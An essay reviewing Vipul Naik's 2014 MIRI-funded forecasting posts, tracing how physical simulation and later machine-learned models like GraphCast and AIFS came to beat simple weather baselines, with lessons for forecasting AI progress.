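# Vipul Naik's 2014 study of weather forecasting and its lessons for forecasting AI

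## What Naik set out to learn, and how the posts were written

In 2014 Vipul Naik wrote a series of posts about forecasting on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He wrote them on contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The series covers economics, politics, business, energy, population and technology, and a good part of it deals with weather and climate. Weather forecasting interested Naik because a complicated method, simulating the atmosphere on computers, had overtaken the simple rules of thumb used before it. He wanted to know how that had happened, whether the same had happened in forecasting the climate decades ahead, and what other forecasters could learn from either case. MIRI itself was interested in forecasting AI, but Naik says little about that directly in the weather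 and climate posts.

### MIRI's question

The project grew out of an argument about whether anyone can usefully prepare for AI long before it arrives. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and the researcher Jonah Sinick worked on the question by email between June and August 2013, and Muehlhauser published the emails in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser 2013). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked how people who knew so little about AI could act on the conclusion that AIs might not be friendly to humans. When Muehlhauser pressed him, it turned out that Aaronson mainly expected AI to be several centuries away, and that he would change his priorities if he gave real weight to its arriving within a few decades. Muehlhauser and Aaronson therefore disagreed about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability.

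Muehlhauser wanted to answer a tougher objection than Aaronson's. If AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how could anyone know what to do about it now? He suspected that there were many weak arguments and historical examples for thinking that narrowly aimed efforts to influence events far in the future have no effect, miss their target or backfire. If so, that would count against MIRI's main activity, mathematical research on "friendly AI" (AI that would reliably act in humanity's interest), and favour broad measures that help in any crisis, such as better decision-making institutions. He asked Sinick for historical cases more than for abstract arguments.

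One of the first cases was the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. An early draft of a paper Muehlhauser had co-written credited Arrhenius with coming within 2°C of the right answer. Sinick looked into it and was less impressed. Arrhenius had the chemistry right, but he badly underestimated how fast emissions would grow and expected warming to do people good. Anyone who had burned more fuel because of his forecast would have done harm. Sinick counted the case as a reason to think less of far-future prediction, even though the central number had held up. This seems a fair reading. MIRI was asking for a lot, because a forecast good enough to act on has to get the consequences roughly right as well as the headline number.

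Naik contributed to this exchange through suggestions that Sinick passed on. He recommended several books, including Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, a popular account of why predictions succeed or fail. He also pointed out that a model's predictions may be modest for the near future and bold for the far future, in which case its early successes are little evidence for the bold predictions. He added that people build models to do well in the near term, so early accuracy is weak evidence for a model, while accuracy that improves over time is stronger evidence.

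Sinick read Silver's chapters on weather and earthquakes and reported back on 25 June 2013. The weather chapter had made him more hopeful about predicting events several decades off, because he would not have expected the meteorologists' kind of analysis to work at all. But he added that weather forecasters "have very good feedback loops", because they find out within days whether they were right. The earthquake chapter was less encouraging. Seismologists have a simple statistical law for how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the models that tried to improve on it had generally done worse. Sinick's optimism seems poorly supported because, as his remark about feedback suggests, success a few days ahead with constant correction is weak evidence about forecasts that nobody can check for thirty years.

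### Naik's job

The page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* on Naik's personal website describes his work there. Sinick recommended him, Muehlhauser interviewed him over Skype in November 2013, and he began on 15 January 2014 as a contractor under Muehlhauser. He first helped with a rough survey of how the world's computing power is distributed, then moved on to forecasting. He stopped in August 2014, before starting a full-time job at the company LiftIgniter. Muehlhauser stepped down as director in May 2015. By then MIRI's research had narrowed to mathematics, and Naik believes it would no longer have sponsored such a project. He mentions that Katja Grace was pursuing loosely similar work at AI Impacts, partly with funds that came through MIRI.

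Naik began with the track record of forecasting in general. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, which he posted on 7 May 2014, covers the Makridakis Competitions, in which researchers ran many forecasting methods on the same sets of data. The third competition, published in 2000, tested 24 methods on 3,003 time series. The organisers concluded from all three competitions that sophisticated methods do not necessarily beat simple ones. The post also covers Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts and about 28,000 predictions, in which the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that extended the existing trend.

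In *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* Naik argued that the Makridakis result has "less to it than meets the eye". He made a comparison with physics, where relativity improves on classical mechanics only in unusual conditions, but satellite navigation depends on that small improvement. A complicated forecasting method may likewise do worse than a simple one at first and overtake it later, once people have more data, more computing power or a more refined version of the method. This is plausible, but anyone whose method is failing can use it as an excuse by claiming that the missing data or computing power will arrive soon. Naik saw this problem and wrote that some sophisticated methods are simply wrong-headed. He asked how one could tell the promising ones in advance, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. He planned to look at the change in weather forecasting and the possible spread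 of neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to many kinds of forecasting.

### Persistence, climatology and forecast skill

To say that a method "works" in weather forecasting, one has to say what it works better than. Naik uses two simple rules for this. *Persistence* is the forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. *Climatology* is the forecast that a day's weather will match the average for that date in past years. Olson (2014), in *We can only forecast the weather a few days into the future*, gives nearly the same definitions while explaining a chart from Silver's book, though he speaks of averaging decades of data where Naik speaks of the last few years. Either rule can serve as a *baseline*, a simple forecasting rule that a more complex method has to beat. *Forecast skill* is how much more accurate a forecast is than a chosen baseline. One common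 way to put a number on it is:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast only as good as the baseline scores 0. A negative score means the forecaster would have done better to use the simple baseline.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A town's average high for this week of the year is 12°C, and Monday's high was 18°C. The table gives the actual high for each of the next four days and three forecasts of it made the day before, with the size of each error in brackets.

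| Day | Actual high (°C) | Persistence | Climatology | Third forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 16 | 18 (2) | 12 (4) | 17 (1) |
| Wednesday | 11 | 16 (5) | 12 (1) | 13 (2) |
| Thursday | 13 | 11 (2) | 12 (1) | 13 (0) |
| Friday | 14 | 13 (1) | 12 (2) | 15 (1) |
| Average error | | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The third forecast has a skill of 1 − 1.0/2.5 = 0.6 against persistence and 1 − 1.0/2.0 = 0.5 against climatology. Climatology was still more accurate on Wednesday, so a single day's result is little evidence of which method is better. The choice of baseline can also determine whether skill is positive or negative. A forecaster with an average error of 2.2°C would have a skill of 0.12 against persistence but −0.1 against climatology.

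Naik says climatology is the better of the two baselines for forecasts a week or more ahead, while persistence does better in some places over a day or two. Neither is much use for predicting rare extremes such as blizzards and hurricanes. For the climate over a century, the counterpart of persistence is a forecast that the average temperature will not change. Naik holds climate models to the same standard as weather models. He writes that a model that cannot consistently beat simple rules "has not really arrived at prime time for forecasting", even if people can learn other things from it.

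### The posts in order

The posts about weather, climate and the lessons for AI came out within a few weeks of each other in summer 2014.

- **Before 23 June.** *Paradigm shifts in forecasting*: how can anyone judge in advance whether a complicated method will overtake the simple ones?
- **23 June.** *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain*: how did forecasters come to beat persistence and climatology, and what follows for forecasting elsewhere?
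- **4 July.** A post on time horizons: how do the difficulties change between forecasting the next hour and forecasting the next century?
- **7 July.** A post on motives and sources: why use climate science as a case study, and what might bias the person doing it?
- **7 July.** *Time series forecasting for global temperature*: what would someone forecast for the next hundred years from the temperature record alone?
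- **8 July.** *Carbon dioxide, climate sensitivity, feedbacks, and the historical record*: how much warming should one expect from a doubling of carbon dioxide, once one looks at the mechanisms?
- **By 9 July.** *The insularity critique of climate science*: did climate scientists fail to learn from forecasting research and other neighbouring fields?
- **9 July.** *Domains of forecasting*: which methods do people use in each field, and how well do they do?
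- **25 July.** A post on scenario planning: does working out several possible futures suit AI progress better than numerical forecasting?
- **30 July.** The concluding tips: what should people who make forecasts, about AI or anything else, take from the whole exercise?

In his first temperature post, Naik took what he called an "outside view", predicting temperatures from their past record without modelling what drives them. In the 8 July post, he moved to a "weak inside view", which brings in the mechanisms, but only as far as a non-specialist understands them.

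### Sources and disclaimers

Naik worked quickly and mostly from other people's summaries. He names three main sources for the weather post: Wikipedia's page on the history of numerical weather prediction (forecasting by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere step by step on a grid), Silver's book, and Peter Lynch's paper *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*. He says that uncited material usually comes from one of these, so readers often cannot tell which source supports a given statement. He could not find Silver's sources online for figures on how much human forecasters add to the computer's output, so he linked to another paper with the data. He wrote that he lacked "a clear grasp of the literature" on how finer grids affect accuracy, and he called his thoughts on machine learning in weather forecasting "uninformed speculation". One early commenter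 praised the account of the years before 1950 but complained that almost all the interesting advances came later.

Naik recommended Silver's book to Sinick in 2013, and Sinick drew his hopeful remark about weather from it. A year later, Naik relied on it for his own account. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different sources.

Naik gives stronger warnings about the climate posts. He says he often cites a blog post or paper for a single graph or calculation, in many cases without having read the rest, and doesn't vouch even for the parts he uses. Several of these sources are blogs, and he points out problems with some of them. He describes himself as quite new to climate science and largely new to statistical analysis, and asks readers for corrections. He later stopped writing the climate posts for lack of time and ability, and called the research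 behind his posts on particular fields "rather superficial" and fit only as a starting point.

*Some historical evaluations of forecasting* and *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* both open with a notice that MIRI had not formally vetted them. The weather post has no such notice, but nothing suggests that MIRI reviewed it more closely. Naik thanks Muehlhauser for early discussions that led to *Paradigm shifts in forecasting*, and Sinick for comments on a draft.

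None of this makes the posts wrong, and Naik is unusually open about where he is guessing. But an earlier episode in the MIRI project shows the danger of relying on summaries. In June 2013 Sinick looked at *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on resource use and collapse, and judged from its reputation and its authors' youth that it had been bound to fail. In July he read most of the book and changed his mind. It made few strong claims and discussed at length the objection he thought it had missed. He now thought that both critics and supporters had misrepresented it.

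Naik named friendly AI as one possible application of what he might learn from climate science. He said the search for such parallels was not driving his inquiry, and the climate posts support this, since they are mostly about temperature records, carbon dioxide and the disputes over both.

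## How physical simulation came to beat simple weather rules

Naik's *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* left open the question of how to tell in advance which complicated methods will overtake the simple ones, and weather was a test case for it. A commenter on that post suggested betting on methods that look good in theory but need more computing power than is yet available. Weather forecasting seems at first to fit this suggestion very well. Meteorologists had nearly all the right equations by 1904, a famous attempt to use them failed in 1922, and computer forecasting began in 1950.

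*Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain* divides weather simulation into three challenges. The theoretical challenge is to write equations for how the atmosphere changes. The measurement challenge is to learn enough about its present state to start the calculation, and the computational challenge is to finish before the predicted weather arrives. In Naik's view, the theory came first, measurement was "largely resolved early on", and computation was the hard part. Meteorologists' histories support this outline but give much more weight to measurement and to the theory that came after 1904.

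### Richardson's failed forecast

In 1901 the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe argued that forecasting meant applying the physics of fluids and heat to the atmosphere. Three years later the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes turned this into a two-step plan, first using observations to establish the current state of the atmosphere and then using the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. He listed seven quantities to track (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of wind) and seven equations linking them. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, one of Naik's main sources, notes that Bjerknes mistakenly included the second law of thermodynamics where he needed an equation for the conservation of water. Bjerknes could not solve the equations numerically, so he proposed working forward graphically from one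 set of charts to the next.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to forecast the weather with arithmetic. He divided the map into cells and calculated how the pressure and wind would change over six hours at two points in central Europe, starting from observations made on 20 May 1910. By Naik's account, this took him six weeks. His result, published in 1922, was that the surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the actual pressure had hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa.

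Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. The two flows are large and nearly equal, so a small error in the wind produces a huge error in the difference between them. The meteorologist Max Margules had warned of this in 1904. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, gives the example of a box of air 15 km across. If the wind enters one side just 1 metre per second faster than it leaves the other, the pressure doubles in about four hours. Richardson's winds and pressures were inconsistent, and the mismatch implied large, fast oscillations called gravity waves. These swing back and forth in the real atmosphere, but Richardson assumed that the rate of change at a single instant would last six hours, which made the error worse.

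Lynch later rebuilt the forecast on a computer with Richardson's grid, equations and data. He got a pressure change of 145.4 hPa where Richardson had 145.1, so Richardson's arithmetic was sound. When Lynch filtered the fast oscillations out of the starting data, the predicted change fell to −0.9 hPa. Richardson had traced the error to the initial winds and proposed five ways of smoothing the data, one of which Lynch describes as closely related to the modern filter.

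Naik writes that Richardson could have made decent predictions by hand if he had adjusted his data in this way. Lynch's reconstruction supports this claim for one six-hour forecast, but not for a daily forecasting service. Richardson's time step was so long that the calculation would have become unstable if he had continued it. He estimated that 64,000 people could do the sums fast enough to be useful, but Lynch's *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction* cites a later estimate of one million.

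A much simpler method had already done better, and anyone comparing the two by their results in 1922 would have chosen it. In 1908 Felix Exner, working in Vienna, published a forecast that moved the pressure pattern eastward at a constant speed, with a correction for heating. His result was unspectacular but realistic.

### Measuring the upper air

The equations used to simulate weather need data from high in the atmosphere as well as from the ground. Naik thought measurement had been fairly easy because people could set up weather stations and relay their readings quickly, but that is true only at ground level. Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, describes how slowly high-altitude data became available. From 1894, American observers flew instruments on kites to about 1.5 km, but never from more than six stations. By 1937, aircraft were taking daily readings from about 30 airports,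 but only up to about 4 km and not in bad weather. Balloons could carry recording instruments higher, but somebody had to find them and read the recordings, which took days or weeks. Regular soundings in all weathers began only around the Second World War, with the radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument that sends back its readings by radio.

Lynch gives four reasons why numerical forecasting was impractical at the time of the First World War, and he puts the lack of upper-air observations first. The others are unstable numerical methods, a poor understanding of the balance between wind and pressure, and the volume of calculation. The first computer forecasts started from conditions about 5 km up, above the reach of the kites and aircraft. A lack of measurements was therefore a critical limit until about ten years before those forecasts. Naik's claim is true only in that the observations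 over North America were good enough to start a forecast from by 1950.

### The ENIAC forecasts

The mathematician John von Neumann saw weather as an ideal problem for the computer he was building at Princeton, and he recruited the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead the work. Charney's group first considered the full equations. These would have brought back Richardson's trouble with unbalanced data, and they also demanded very short time steps. A calculation of this kind stays stable only if the fastest wave crosses no more than about one grid cell per step:

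time step ≤ grid spacing ÷ speed of the fastest wave

Gravity waves are fast, so the full equations needed more steps than the available machines could handle. Charney found a way to simplify the equations so that gravity waves dropped out. Even then, a version with several layers was too demanding for ENIAC, the only computer available in 1950. The group settled on a single layer and one equation:

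d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth rotates. The equation means that a parcel of air keeps the same total spin as it moves. If it drifts north, f increases, so ζ must decrease by the same amount. Few meteorologists expected such a simple equation to give accurate forecasts.

Five meteorologists worked on the ENIAC computer for 33 days and nights, using a grid of 19 by 16 points and about 100,000 punched cards. They produced four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute. All four were hindcasts, covering days in early 1949 that had already passed. The first real-time forecasts came from Stockholm in 1954, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015).

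Naik calls the ENIAC run successful without comparing it with persistence. Lynch (2008) made that comparison in *The ENIAC Forecasts* by re-running all four cases on a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and the S1 score, which measures errors in that surface's slope, and so in the pattern of highs and lows. Lower is better for both.

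| Case | Height error, persistence (m) | Height error, ENIAC equation (m) | Height error, revised equation (m) | S1, persistence | S1, ENIAC equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 113 | 107 | 62 | 61 |
| 2 | 115 | 99 | 89 | 63 | 46 |
| 3 | 89 | 93 | 88 | 58 | 46 |
| 4 | 81 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 39 |

Persistence had the smaller height error in three of the four cases, though two of those were nearly ties. On the S1 score, the ENIAC equation did about as well as persistence in one case and clearly better in the other three. *M-ENIAC* (2023), a machine-learning recreation of the forecasts, points out that the work led to considerable investment even though most of the forecasts were worse than persistence. The investment was right, but a strict rule of funding only methods that already beat the baseline might have prevented it.

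Lynch used the revised equation in the table to test a suggestion by the meteorologist Norman Phillips. It keeps a small term that Charney's group had dropped, and on the same grid it beats persistence on height error in three cases out of four. The group's forecasts had narrowly lost to persistence, so refining the equation alone could have been enough to beat it. The group's choice was sensible because its data came as heights and testing alternatives on ENIAC took a great deal of work.

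More elaborate physics did not help at first. After some tuning, Charney's group reproduced a severe storm of November 1950 with two- and three-layer models, but this apparent breakthrough was something of a fluke. American forecasters began routine computer forecasts in 1955 with a three-layer model, found that such models did consistently worse than the single-layer equation, and went back to a single layer in 1958. The full equations returned in 1966, when the US National Meteorological Center began using a six-layer version and forecasts improved at once. By then researchers had learned how to balance the starting data, and the center had a faster computer.

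Physical simulation overtook simple weather rules gradually. Benjamin, Brown and colleagues write in *100 Years of Progress in Forecasting and NWP Applications* that from about 1958 to 1960 forecasters used computer output for the upper air, but still had to infer surface conditions and rainfall from it. Britain's first useful computer forecasts of rain came from a ten-layer model in 1972.

### What a finer grid costs

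A finer grid usually gives a better forecast, but Naik explains why it takes much more computing. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. Halving the time step as well doubles the number of steps, so the forecast needs 2⁴ = 16 times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, a forecasting centre can run the finer grid after four doublings, or about eight years.

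The record of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fits this well. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the centre's grid spacing fell from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. It therefore halved about 4.5 times in 37 years, or once every 8.1 years. The close match is partly luck. Bauer and colleagues estimate that computing power grew tenfold every five years, or doubled every 18 months, which would allow the grid spacing to halve every six years. Forecasters presumably used the rest of the added computing power for other things, including running the same forecast many times.

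### Chaos and ensemble forecasts

Physical simulations need many runs because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting state grow into large ones. Naik lists these sources of error: sparse or faulty instruments, computer rounding, and events outside the model, such as crowds setting off firecrackers.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a temperature error starts at 0.25°C and doubles every two days. After eight days it reaches 4°C, and the forecast is useless. Halving the initial error to 0.125°C extends the useful range to ten days, and halving it again adds only two more. This may partly explain why huge improvements in instruments and computers have produced steady but modest gains.

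An ensemble forecast turns this problem into a statement of probability. One kind varies the initial conditions:

1. Forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere from observations.
2. They make perhaps 50 copies of it, each altered slightly within the range of likely error.
3. They run the model forward from every copy.
4. They count the results. If 40 of the 50 runs bring rain to a town, they forecast an 80% chance of rain.

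If the runs stay close together, forecasters can be more confident in the forecast than if the runs diverge early. The other kind of ensemble combines several different models, so its spread reflects uncertainty about how the atmosphere works as well as about its present state.

Naik says forecasters generally use altered starting states and turn to a collection of models for forecasts a week or more ahead. ECMWF does not follow that division strictly. According to Lynch, in 2007 it ran 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states for its medium-range predictions, and it also used ensembles of its own model for forecasts a month ahead. Bauer and colleagues add that forecasters also vary the model's treatment of physical processes within an ensemble. ECMWF and its American counterpart have run ensembles routinely since the early 1990s, long after simulation had proved its value. Ensembles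 mainly extended the useful range of forecasts and helped users judge how far to trust them.

### Satellites and data assimilation

Naik mentions satellites only as one of many later improvements in measurement. A commenter fairly complained that he covered the years after 1950 too thinly, since measurement kept improving in those years.

A model needs a value in every cell, while instruments cover only some of them. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which merges new observations into a recent forecast and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single number the rule is:

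new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K = (forecast error)² ÷ [(forecast error)² + (observation error)²]

Suppose the forecast for a place is 10°C, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1°C. The thermometer reading then gets a weight of K = 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, so the next forecast starts from 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4°C. Real systems do this for the whole globe, with about ten million observations a day. In 1997 ECMWF introduced 4D-Var, a method that searches for the starting state that makes the model's run fit all the observations over a period of hours as closely as possible.

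The clearest evidence that data mattered comes from comparing the hemispheres. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the Northern. Bauer and colleagues show the gap closing after 1999 and credit the better use of satellite data through methods of this type. The same global models and computers produce both sets of forecasts, so faster computers alone cannot explain why the gap closed.

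Researchers traced the error in a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they re-ran the forecast and kept that region close to the observed state, the error over Europe fell by about half. Scarce observations were still limiting forecasts more than sixty years after ENIAC.

### How much of the progress came from computers

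Naik credits faster computers with "the bulk of the progress" since 1950. Forecasters have gained about one day of useful range per decade over this period. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), a five-day forecast today is as good as a one-day forecast was in 1982.

The best support for Naik's claim comes from Thompson and colleagues, who compared the computing power of the US weather agency NOAA with its errors in forecasting temperature. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power went with a drop of about a third of a degree. For forecasts three to seven days ahead, differences in computing power accounted statistically for 73–94% of the variation in error. Shuman, who worked at the National Meteorological Center, wrote in 1977 that advances in computer power had determined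 how fast forecasting improved.

These percentages probably overstate computing power's contribution. Computing power rose steadily over the decades while errors fell, and anything else that rose steadily, such as the supply of satellite data, would show a similar correlation. Thompson and colleagues reply that NOAA tests whether longer calculations improve its forecasts. Those tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not establish how much of the improvement it caused. Thompson and colleagues also count the algorithms needed to use the extra power as part of its contribution.

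Other results point to gains from better methods. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006) used a coarse model's past forecasts to correct its new ones. Their probability forecasts for the second week ahead were more skilful than the official US ones, which came from higher-resolution models. According to Silver's figures, which Naik repeats, human forecasters also improved on the computer's rainfall forecasts by about 25% and its temperature forecasts by about 10%, even as the models got better.

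Computing was indispensable and may well have been the largest single cause of progress, but a more exact claim is hard to defend. Bauer and colleagues say that the contributions of models, data and assimilation are difficult to separate because each improves the others. Naik similarly notes that faster computers let researchers test more algorithms, and that the better algorithms remain useful afterwards. This fits poorly with his claim about what caused the bulk of the progress.

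### What made success possible

Naik does not list conditions for success, so the table below reconstructs them from the history. It also includes a judgement of what a careful observer could have known in 1922.

| Condition | When forecasters had it | Visible in 1922? |
|---|---|---|
| Known equations | Nearly complete by 1904 | Yes. Physicists had already established the laws |
| Daily feedback | From the start | Yes. Anyone could check a forecast the next day |
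| Dense data | Upper air from about 1940, good global coverage from the late 1990s | Partly. The gap was obvious, but the radiosonde lay in the future |
| Growing computing power | From about 1950 | No. Richardson called computing faster than the weather "a dream" |
| Ensembles | Early 1990s | No, although simulation beat the simple rules without them |

Weather forecasters have always had daily feedback, so it is easy to overlook. Bauer and colleagues consider it a fundamental advantage over many other sciences because forecasters can test every change to a model against the actual weather. Known equations may be less essential than they once seemed, since machine-learned weather models can now forecast without solving them.

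Someone following the commenter's rule of betting on good theory that needs more computing power than is available would have backed Richardson's method. But the rule would have implied that the method lacked only computing power, when it also needed upper-air data, stable numerical methods and balanced starting conditions. Richardson's failure had a specific cause, which he largely identified in his own book, and that seems a better reason for patience than a general promise that bigger computers will help. Still, this is a single case, and Naik chose it knowing that it had ended well, so it doesn't show how often methods never worked despite equally good explanations for their early failures.

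Naik found it surprising that enough people believed in the approach to make weather one of the first uses of computers, and he did not explain how they knew. Lynch's history gives part of the explanation. Von Neumann estimated how much computing the equations would need and tentatively concluded that his planned machine could handle it. At a conference in Princeton in August 1946, meteorologists discussed Richardson's forecast at length and identified the short time step and the unreliable wind data as the obstacles. Charney spent the next few years finding a way around both.

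## Forecasts scored against simple baselines, from days to a century

When Naik wrote in 2014, physical simulation clearly beat persistence and climatology, but only for about a week ahead. Olson reproduces Silver's chart, in which commercial temperature forecasts were within 4°F up to three days ahead, while climatology was off by as much as 7°F. If those figures are average errors, the forecasts had a skill of about 0.4 against climatology. Beyond a week, the forecasts did worse than the historical average.

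Forecasts days and weeks ahead have changed a lot since then, mostly because of machine learning. There is much less evidence about forecasts decades ahead.

### Human forecasters and Naik's guess

Human forecasters improved on the computer's output by about 25% for rainfall and 10% for temperature, and these margins stayed roughly constant for decades. *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain* reports Silver's explanation that people see patterns computers miss, and that they notice when a simulation is building up a weather system that other influences would damp down.

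Naik guessed that machine learning would replace this human contribution but not the core of the simulation. A program trained to recognize visual patterns could interpret the simulation's output and use past climate data to help reject implausible results. The guess turned out to be mostly wrong, but it was sensible in 2014, when the equations worked well and human judgement was the part nobody had automated.

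### GraphCast and GenCast

Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a machine-learned weather model, meaning that it learns from past data how the atmosphere changes and solves no equations of motion. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe how it makes a forecast:

1. It takes in the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours earlier, with 227 values at each of about a million grid points.
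2. A neural network passes this information between near and distant points on a coarser mesh, then predicts the state six hours ahead.
3. The model feeds its prediction back in as input and repeats the process, 40 times for a ten-day forecast.

The developers trained the network on weather from 1979 to 2017, adjusting its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error of its predictions. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. HRES, which was then ECMWF's best single forecast based on physical equations, took about an hour.

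Lam and colleagues compared the two on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a lead time. For 2018, a year outside the training data, GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, which the ENIAC group forecast in 1950, its errors were about 7–14% smaller. The targets on which it was less accurate were mostly in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training.

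One objection is that squared error favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town has an expected squared error of 400, summed over both towns. A forecast of 10 metres per second in each has an error of only 200, although neither town will get that wind. GraphCast's forecasts blur in this way at longer range, so Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that minimised each one's error. GraphCast still did better on 88% of targets.

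GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces an ensemble of sharp forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, explain that it starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines the noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise leads to a different future, so 50 runs give 50 possible futures. They scored it against ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

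CRPS = (average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

A lower score is better. If two members predict 11°C and 15°C and the outcome is 15°C, their average distance from the outcome is 2. The average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is also 2. Subtracting half of this from the first average gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 13°C would score 2. GenCast had the better score on 97.4% of 1,320 targets in 2019.

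Price and colleagues also estimated how much the forecasts were worth to decision-makers, with climatology as the baseline. If a cyclone would cost an unprepared town 100 times as much as preparing would, the town should prepare whenever the chance of a cyclone exceeds 1%. For such a town, GenCast's five-day forecasts were worth about twice as much as ENS's.

These were strong results, but both comparisons used past years, and both left rainfall out of the main scores because the developers distrusted the rainfall data. ECMWF also halved the grid spacing of ENS in 2023, so GenCast beat an older version.

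### The operational record

Daily use has since settled most of these doubts. ECMWF began running its own machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based model over the medium range (up to about 15 days). Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10%, which is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. The physics-based model had also improved. An upgrade in November 2024 gave its ensemble the largest gain in upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011.

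AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based model but underestimates their strength. ECMWF's advisory committee also noted that AIFS had lost a little skill over the previous year, as had other machine-learned models.

The best evidence from outside ECMWF comes from hurricane forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports scores compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Up to early September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most ranges in 2025. Human forecasters refine the official forecasts, and *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that they have used DeepMind's model since 2025. Their forecasts were therefore less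 accurate than those of a model they could consult.

Part of that gap is deliberate. Computer forecasts can swing back and forth every few hours, but the center's forecasters change theirs gradually because officials have to plan evacuations around them. Lowry says they knowingly give up some accuracy for this consistency. The forecasters still contribute something useful that average track error doesn't measure. None of this directly updates Silver's figures, which concern everyday rain and temperature.

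For hurricane intensity, DeepMind's model is only about as accurate as the official forecast. The most accurate forecasts in 2026 came from an automatic aid that combines the best models and corrects their biases, which is close to the use Naik had in mind for machine learning. ECMWF's machine-learned model did worse on intensity than a simple climatology, so a model can beat the best physical simulation on most measures and still lose to a simple baseline on an important one. In August 2026, ECMWF added a correction to the single-run version that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

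### What these models still take from physics

Operational machine-learned models replace the simulation step but still rely on physical simulation for their training data. They learn mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF builds it by data assimilation, using a physics-based model to fill in the places where nobody took a measurement. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the training data for the AIFS ensemble also included eight years of the physics-based system's estimates of the atmosphere.

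Each new forecast also needs a starting state, which physics-based data assimilation supplies. In 2025, an upgrade to the physics-based model changed the soil moisture in these starting states, and AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS had learned a false relationship in which wet soil led to rain. The developers corrected the starting states and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture. A model built on physical equations can also go wrong when its inputs change, but it cannot learn this kind of false relationship from its data.

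ECMWF still runs both systems and upgraded them together in May 2026. AIFS uses a 31 km grid, and the physics-based model uses a 9 km grid. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model "indispensable" for fine detail and for the links between atmosphere and ocean.

This dependence on ERA5 and a physics-based starting state may not last. In November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* described a prototype that uses neither. It learns from observations alone and starts from the last 30 hours of them. It runs every day, though so far it uses only some of the available instruments. If it matches AIFS, Naik's guess will have been wrong about data assimilation as well as the core.

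### From the next hour to the next century

Naik separates weather and climate forecasts by how far ahead they look, because different things matter at each range.

| Time ahead | What matters, by Naik's account |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes to 2 hours ("nowcasting") | The atmosphere as it is now |
| 1–2 days | The atmosphere; forecasts are generally reliable |
| 3–14 days | The atmosphere; skill is clear for a week and small after that |
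| Seasons, up to about 2 years | The oceans, especially the warm and cool phases of the Pacific (El Niño and La Niña) |
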